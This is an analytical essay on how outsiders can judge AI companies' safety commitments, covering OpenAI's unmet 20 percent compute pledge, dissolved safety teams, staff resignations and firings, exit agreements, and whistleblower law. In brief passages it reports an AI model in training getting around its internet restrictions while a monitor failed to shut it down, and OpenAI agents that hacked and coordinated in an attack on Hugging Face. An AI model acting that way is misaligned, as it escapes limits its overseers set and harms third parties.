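In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Six anonymous sources who knew the team's work said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence in the company to win arguments over computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

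The team still published research. In December 2023, it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. But Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, and the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them elsewhere.

Leike said publicly that he resigned after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's core priorities and reaching a "breaking point", and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and was finding it harder and harder to do its research.

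OpenAI kept paying the 25 people, so in a narrow sense the installments continued. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that summer that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. This is one former employee's estimate, but it shows how a company can lose about half of its specialists without dismissing anyone.

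### What became of the 20 percent

All of Kahn's sources agreed that Superalignment never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got much less, through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between revisions, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Five sources said the shortage worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

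In 2026, The New Yorker reported a more precise figure, according to Tech Brew. The team had reportedly received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Because older chips are generally slower, a team's share of the chips can overstate its share of the computing power. A team with 2 percent of a company's chips, running at a third of the average speed, would have about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

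It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and suggested several possible ways. In the table below, 100 units represent all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, running for a year.

| Possible meaning | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
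| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 percent in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 percent in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise would give the team four times as much computing power as the others. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of it at the end, 1 or 2 percent in the first year was on schedule, and the team was disbanded before it received the rest. Researchers can plan very little around a promise that allows this.

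In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honor its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the computing power for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced, introducing it with the words "as we said last july".

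OpenAI is right that it never promised all the computing power to Superalignment, since it had expected many teams to contribute. But in its announcement, OpenAI reserved that computing power for aligning superintelligent systems and listed the safety of current models as separate work. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is a much wider category that could include training the next chatbot on human feedback or monitoring customers for misuse, both of which OpenAI would have done anyway. Under that definition, OpenAI might have met its target in 2023 without changing anything.

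Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", as had the senators' question. A reader of either could easily have thought that OpenAI had promised to use a fifth of all its computing power for safety, including any it acquired later.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

As OpenAI grows, a fifth of its 2023 computing power falls further below a fifth of its current total. If its computing power grows tenfold, OpenAI can keep its promise in full with 2% of the new total.

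| Total computing power | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (July 2023) | 20% | 5% |
| 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

To keep safety's share at 20 percent throughout, OpenAI would have to raise its allocation from 20 units to 200. If computing power grew steadily over the four years, 20 units a year would be about 5 percent of the four-year total, and 5 units a year about 1.3 percent.

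Tenfold growth is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the company that it had since committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years and to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to deliver. Growth has also made the promise easier to keep. A company with 1,000 units could provide all 20 units of the smaller version in a single year with 2 percent of its computing power. What sounded like a large sacrifice in 2023 could therefore be a much smaller one by the end, but late delivery would not help researchers who needed the chips in 2024.

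### The teams that followed

OpenAI has since ended two more teams and reorganized a fourth so thoroughly that outsiders disagree about whether it still exists.

| Team | Purpose | End | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of superhuman AI | May 2024 | About 25 people moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | October 2024 | Some moved to the chief economist, others elsewhere |
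| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Disputed, July 2026 | Specialist leads report to the head of safety |

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI distributed his staff among other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but that Brundage did not say where the others were going.

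In May 2026, lawyers for OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on one of the dissolved teams, as a witness in his lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI let members of the dissolved teams look for other jobs in the company, but this did not necessarily let them continue their research. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and left.

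OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required massive computing power, the kind Microsoft supplied. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it. Her reported testimony does not show how much computing power Superalignment received. Other witnesses, including OpenAI's chief futurist, denied that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

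Joshua Achiam had led Mission Alignment since its creation in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that he became chief futurist when OpenAI broke up the team. Mission Alignment may have resembled Superalignment mostly in name, although Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor. Its seven people promoted the company's mission and were no replacement for Superalignment's 25 technical researchers. An outsider who only counted teams would have missed this difference.

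Achiam resigned in July 2026, and a few days later Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, announced his departure. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Stan points out that OpenAI had already placed its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years.

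### A team that may or may not exist

A team's name may tell an outsider little about it, as OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another job in 2024, and his successor left the team in 2025. By then OpenAI described preparedness work as spread across several teams. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head, who would study how models could cause severe harm, test their abilities and set risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who no longer held the post by August 2026.

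That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told reporters that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its earlier story and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head.

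The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also published the denial, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that neither side disputed the new arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams were responsible for separate risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. An outsider cannot tell whether the work has become better or worse from how the arrangement is described, whether the company calls it a team with several leaders or a critic calls it the end of the team.

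### The case for spreading safety work through the company

OpenAI has defended its reorganizations on similar grounds since 2024. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on studying models under development than on theories of how to control much more capable ones. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that in 2026 Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

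Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave a more practical reason for the July merger. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A safety team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can recommend a delay or an extra filter, but is too late to suggest different training.

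Superalignment's history gives this argument some support. It was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise, and managers still refused its requests for chips. Researchers who work alongside the people training the main models might get more done, even if they are unknown outside the company. Holmes raised this possibility in 2024 in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough weight. OpenAI's training pauses in the months after the 2026 merger also suggest that the company could still stop training after integrating its safety team.

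### What critics think the company loses

Critics worry that safety work may be less independent when the heads of research and safety both report to one vice president, who is also responsible for how quickly the research advances. She can settle a serious disagreement between them herself, and even if she judges well, fewer people will learn that they disagreed. If the two heads reported separately to the chief executive, the disagreement would probably reach the chief executive.

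The Next Web raises a related objection, that no single team now looks at all the risks together. Risks can combine, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents that could hack also coordinated with each other. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead might each see only part of such a problem. OpenAI can answer that Jain oversees both. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and authority she has, which outsiders don't know.

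The change in the research itself is easier to see. OpenAI moved researchers from methods for controlling superhuman systems, which had no obvious commercial use in 2023, to tests of its next model, which do. The move may have made the researchers more useful in the short run, but it made their salaries weaker evidence of commitment.

Integration could therefore make OpenAI's models safer while making its commitment to safety harder to see. Outsiders could judge that commitment better if OpenAI published how often safety staff delayed launches before and after each reorganization.

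The departures are weaker evidence against the company than the headlines suggest. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer also left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. The chief revenue officer had been there less than a year, but her exit doesn't prove that OpenAI had lost interest in revenue. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had replaced Heidecke to release products faster.

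OpenAI immediately hired a new chief revenue officer from outside, but it divided up the work of three safety teams when their leaders left or changed jobs. The public complaints also come from people who worked on safety at the company. Leike blamed the company's priorities, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

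### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also reorganized its safety work, combining existing and new groups into a single AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024, three months before OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. In August 2024, its AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. A safety team inside a large company can evidently last and grow, though Google's advertising income makes such a team easy to afford.

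Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. By 2026 it was telling the Future of Life Institute that it had a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment. The end of a team is therefore not a reliable guide to what a company will do later either.

Around the start of 2026, three people who had worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. According to the second-hand count from that March, the company had two or three safety staff. A few resignations can end a team that small without management deciding to close it.

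### What a payroll can prove

A safety payroll is an installment cost, and OpenAI's record shows how easily a company can stop paying it or redirect the money. When OpenAI ended Superalignment, it lost two prominent researchers, received hostile press and had to answer questions from senators. It still went on to break up two more teams, and its annualized revenue had reached about $40 billion by August 2026, according to CTech.

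Outsiders should therefore discount the years that a company has not yet paid for. Suppose the company in the worked example, whose team costs 200 a year, announces a four-year program. If it keeps its word, it will spend 800. If there is an even chance after each year that it ends the team, its expected spending is 200 + 100 + 50 + 25, or 375. The first 200 is still a real cost, and it pays for research, as Superalignment's spending did.

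To address this weakness, Quek proposed backing the installments with a public promise to continue them. OpenAI tried this with its 20 percent pledge, but it set no schedule, didn't define how the share would be measured, and appointed nobody to check. When the team ran short of chips, outsiders learned of it only because insiders talked to a journalist, and OpenAI could still say it was keeping its word.

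A safety team's age is better evidence of a company's commitment than the team's announcement. Suppose half of all companies are steady and have a 90 percent chance of keeping a safety team each year, while the rest are fickle and have a 50 percent chance. A new team then has a 70 percent chance of surviving its first year. After a team has lasted three years, the probability that its company is steady rises from 50 to about 85 percent, and the team's chance of surviving another year rises to 84 percent. This assumes that the company remains the same type, which a new chief executive or a public share offering could change.

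## What departing safety staff tell outsiders

Safety staff see which warnings managers overrule, which tests are cut short to meet a launch date, and whether the company delivers the resources it promised, such as computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team. An employer can restrict what they say about this but has less control over whether they join, stay or leave. These decisions give outsiders some evidence of what the staff have seen.

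### What a resignation costs

A resignation is a signal from the employee, not the company, but Spence's test still applies. It is informative if someone leaving for an ordinary reason would not have accepted the same loss. AI companies pay staff partly in stock or options that vest, or become theirs, only after they work for a set period. Suppose a researcher has options worth $1 million that vest in two months. She will probably wait if she is tired or bored, but she may not if she thinks her work is helping to cause a disaster. Leaving early therefore separates the two motives, unless a new employer makes up what she lost, as companies competing for researchers sometimes do.

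An employee who reviews new models also gives up influence when she resigns, because she can no longer ask for a delay from inside the company and can only argue for one in public. This is a real sacrifice if her managers listened to her. If they ignored her, she loses little influence by leaving, so her resignation is weaker evidence of conviction. But the fact that they ignored her may be the most useful thing she could tell an outsider about the company.

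Many departures are hard to interpret because people also leave when they burn out, quarrel with a manager, accept a better offer or decide that another line of research is more promising. In August 2024, Fortune named eight people whose departures had reduced OpenAI's safety staff, including the cofounder John Schulman, who was moving to Anthropic to work on alignment. Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, though the move looks like a judgment against OpenAI. Brundage, who resigned two months later, wanted more freedom to publish and also thought that no frontier AI company was ready for AGI. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

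Even when an employee gives up a lot to resign, her resignation proves only that she is sincere. She may have misjudged the danger, or she may know one team well but the rest of the company only through rumor.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which could refer to a suppressed safety warning or to the compromises people make in almost any workplace. The letter also mentioned several connected crises besides AI and his interest in studying poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of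 safety.

Two days later, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay that was much more specific. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's strategy, above all its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company reasons to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it had said that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Hitzig's essay is good evidence of a dispute about OpenAI's business model, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI takes enough care with dangerous capabilities.

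### Jacob Coxon leaves before his options vest

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a post on X. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he complained of unsafe development practices and of people underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 had implied that one company was better than the other, but Coxon accused the whole industry of gambling with people's lives.

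*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes an Axios interview in which Coxon said he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Leaving then was more expensive than usual because Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and was reportedly aiming for a listing as early as mid-October (Fortune, 2026). Employees' stock normally becomes much easier to sell after a listing. If Coxon's account of the options is right, burnout or boredom explains his timing badly, since neither would have given him a reason to leave before the options vested.

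*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger had no obvious career reason to say this weeks before his employer's stock listing, so his statement is credible for much the same reason as Coxon's resignation. It also suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can criticize the company in public, at least when they reveal no secrets.

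### David Robinson's essay

Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling catastrophic risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), so he was one of the few people who could compare that many launches.

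Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports his argument that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

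OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not outgrow its ability to manage them, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was also tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures are relevant, but several of them followed failures, which is the pattern Robinson was complaining about.

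Much of the departing OpenAI employee's evidence was already public, including that a monitoring system alerted staff when a model in training got around its internet restrictions but failed to shut the model down automatically as designed. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. This detail is more useful because only an insider could supply it. If OpenAI did employ such people and he never met them, it could show this by naming them.

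Online skeptics asked how much stock Robinson held, and some suspected that frightening essays help advertise a company before it goes public. Another proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. This would help outsiders judge what a person gave up by resigning, because someone who has already sold enough stock to retire gives up less. But one of Robinson's defenders replied that people without money can't afford to speak, and that an author's wealth doesn't make a statement false. If only rich former employees can take the risk of speaking, dismissing them would leave outsiders with few critics to listen to.

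### The three dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. A resignation is the employee's choice and can show outsiders what she would sacrifice for her beliefs, whereas a dismissal is the company's choice and shows what it is prepared to punish.

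In its first statement, OpenAI accused three safety researchers of going outside company procedures and breaking the trust essential to its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

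The fired safety researchers told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. Korbak said the company blamed how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had shared.

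Judgment of the case depends mostly on what information they shared, which is unknown. If they sent out details that would help a thief copy a model, OpenAI was enforcing ordinary security, but if they gave METR an embarrassing fact that it needed for its investigation, OpenAI was weakening an outside check on itself. Achiam, who had left the company in July, made a similar point. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

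OpenAI had been in a dispute like this before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. By his account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he had shown outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI after removing anything sensitive, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. Both cases are consistent with OpenAI being strict about secrets, but also with it being hostile to critics.

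The effect on the remaining staff may be the same either way. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, but may not know exactly where the limit was. A cautious employee will then tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow, which makes the evaluators' reports less informative. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing what the three shared, by publishing the rule with examples of what staff may discuss. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at the company.

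### How contracts kept former staff quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to keep former employees from criticizing it. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested stock, in some cases worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep the stock, but he didn't know it would when he refused, so his refusal was an unusually strong signal.

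Exit agreements that bar criticism of the company mislead outsiders who treat silence as contentment. Suppose ten researchers leave in a year, and four of them would criticize the company if they were free to. If the agreement silences three of those four, outsiders hear from one critic, and the other nine appear to have left for ordinary reasons. A clause that keeps the agreement secret makes this worse, because outsiders who don't know about the agreement have no reason to discount the silence.

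Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested stock, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take the stock back. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested stock. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said in July 2024 that it would stop.

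In the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to give up contracts that forbid criticism about risks, allow open criticism, and set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. The following month, U.S. senators asked in their letter about the 20 percent pledge whether OpenAI followed its own supplier code, which requires strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels.

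Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements, which survived the reforms of 2024, are part of the reason. A former employee can now call a launch reckless but still risks a lawsuit for publishing the test results that would prove it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overrides some of these contracts. It forbids frontier AI developers to silence or punish "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill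 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Examples include a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the company punished them partly because of a protected report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

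Newspapers, social media and independent evaluators such as METR are not on this list. SB 53's special protection doesn't cover an essay like Robinson's, a post like Coxon's or a conversation like Korbak's with METR, though other laws might help in particular cases. The protection also excludes contractors and most engineers who build the models, even if they notice a danger first. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary that combines reports and keeps them anonymous, so readers may learn that employees raised alarms but not which company they concerned.

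A federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and two representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even where no law forbids the conduct, which matters because few laws apply to AI. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly protects reports to authorities and inside the company, so it would do more to inform officials than the public.

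### Why a count of resignations misleads

The number of public resignations depends on how many worried people a company hired in the first place. Consider three invented companies:

| Company | Safety staff | Chance that each resigns in public protest in a year | Expected public resignations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, large safety team | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Careless, large safety team | 200 | 3% | 6 |
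| Careless, tiny safety team | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |

The careless company with the tiny team can expect one public resignation roughly every seven years, and the careful company about 13 times as many. Dividing by the number of staff corrects for size, but a team of five produces too few resignations to estimate a rate. Dividing also doesn't correct for whom a company hires. People who joined because they feared AI are more likely to resign over it than people who wanted an interesting job, so a company can avoid public resignations by hiring people who don't worry about AI. Platformer describes an earlier version of this hiring effect at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic workers to build safeguards.

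Ordinary turnover also makes departures harder to interpret. If 15 percent of a 200-person safety staff leave every year for reasons unrelated to safety, that is 30 departures, enough for a journalist to report an exodus at any company, while the 170 who stayed get no coverage. Press coverage also blurs the reasons for leaving. Entrepreneur's full headline attributed a warning that the world was in peril to researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the words were Sharma's, and Hitzig had written about advertising. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered Brundage's exit together with a former researcher's allegation, largely unrelated to safety, that OpenAI had broken copyright law.

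Staying is informative too, but only when leaving would be easy. A researcher with $5 million in unvested stock may stay at a company she distrusts. A researcher who has sold her stock and has offers elsewhere shows more confidence in the company by staying, or at least a belief that she can still do some good there.

Outsiders can learn more from how departures differ than from how many there are. If several people left at different times, gave up a lot and independently described the same problem, it would be hard to attribute their accounts to burnout or a grudge. Leike in 2024 and Robinson in 2026 both said that OpenAI put products or launches ahead of care, but Robinson almost certainly knew of Leike's complaint, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

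### Careful people in a careless company

Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company still failed to take enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. If he is right, evidence from hiring or elsewhere that a company employs conscientious people doesn't show that the company will act conscientiously.

This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Suppose each launch carries a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, and the people who approve it reasonably judge the benefits worth the risk. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 46 percent. Those people may never have approved a risk that large, because they considered each launch separately. Learning from earlier problems could lower the risk, which is OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, but more capable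 models could raise it faster.

The race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe can have a similar effect, because staff at each company may sincerely believe that a delay would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Coxon cited competitive pressure as a reason for leaving, and his careful colleagues could not remove that pressure by working more carefully.

Those who stay often accept much of this. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind training on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board a few weeks before Robinson's essay, which quoted his view that there is a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. People with similar fears can make opposite decisions because they disagree about where they can do the most good. Those who defend staying give the same reason Carlsmith and Karnofsky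 give for joining, that the companies would continue without such people and take less care.

Ellen's objection to judging each job separately applies to this defense too. One researcher's departure changes little, but 200 specialists who each stay for this reason may provide the skill and good reputation that the company needs to keep going. Whether they should leave together depends on whether the company would slow down or quickly find less worried replacements. Nobody has tested this at a frontier AI company.

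Staff could make their presence more informative by saying in advance what would cause them to leave. Suppose a researcher publicly promised to resign if her company released a model that had failed its safety tests. If she still worked there a year later, outsiders would have some evidence that the company had not released one. The promise would also make it harder for her to stay after such a release, and her employer would know that it risked losing her.

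## Giving up revenue: withheld models, refused contracts and pauses

A company can give up revenue for safety by withholding a finished model, turning down a customer or stopping its training runs, much as a researcher who resigns over safety gives up money and influence. These decisions may cost far more than a safety team's salaries, but the cost is harder to measure. Salaries appear in the accounts, whereas forgone revenue has to be estimated because nobody can observe what the company would have earned if it had decided otherwise.

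### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not release it publicly until March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". He said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would push competitors to release powerful models without adequate safeguards.

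CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* cited the delay as an example of a costly signal. Anthropic had waited until another company released a similarly capable product and had accepted the loss of possible revenue, which CSET counted as an installment cost. CSET thought less of OpenAI's attempt at a signal, a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks that was released with the model. The installment label fits the delay while it lasted, since Anthropic lost more potential customers each month and could have stopped the losses at any time by releasing Claude. After ChatGPT had won most of the market, the loss was closer to a sunk cost, which doesn't bind Anthropic now.

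Altman objected to the report because Helen Toner, one of its authors, sat on OpenAI's board. Their quarrel contributed to the conflict that led to his dismissal in November 2023. Toner had co-written the report as a CSET director, and its advice was for policymakers, not OpenAI. Her board seat doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to read it carefully.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. Suppose Anthropic's managers thought in mid-2022 that a chatbot had a 5 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 95 percent chance of earning nothing. They would have put the cost of not releasing it at $500 million, a twentieth of what it might seem in hindsight. A costly signal shows how much the sender was willing to give up, so Amodei could be right about how much Anthropic lost and still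 overstate how much it knowingly sacrificed.

Companies also hold back chatbots for commercial reasons. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from general release before ChatGPT came out, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged Google's reputation. Anthropic had no search business to protect, but it was a small research company, and a popular product would have needed chips and staff it may not have had. A similar startup without a commitment to safety would probably have been more eager to launch, if only to attract investors.

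Outsiders could not check any of this at the time. Anthropic explained the delay publicly only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how valuable such a product was. An unannounced delay, like a secret safety team, earns no public credit, though Anthropic was describing its cautious approach to some investors and potential recruits. It is also unclear whether the delay achieved much. Some observers suspect that people at OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release because they had heard about Claude, but this is a guess.

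### Mythos for selected customers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had equally capable models.

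Anthropic still sold Mythos to partners under the restriction. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists a partner price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) According to WaveSpeed, the program has roughly 50 organizations, and Anthropic gave $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. If running the model costs a quarter of the list price, the credits cost Anthropic about $25 million.

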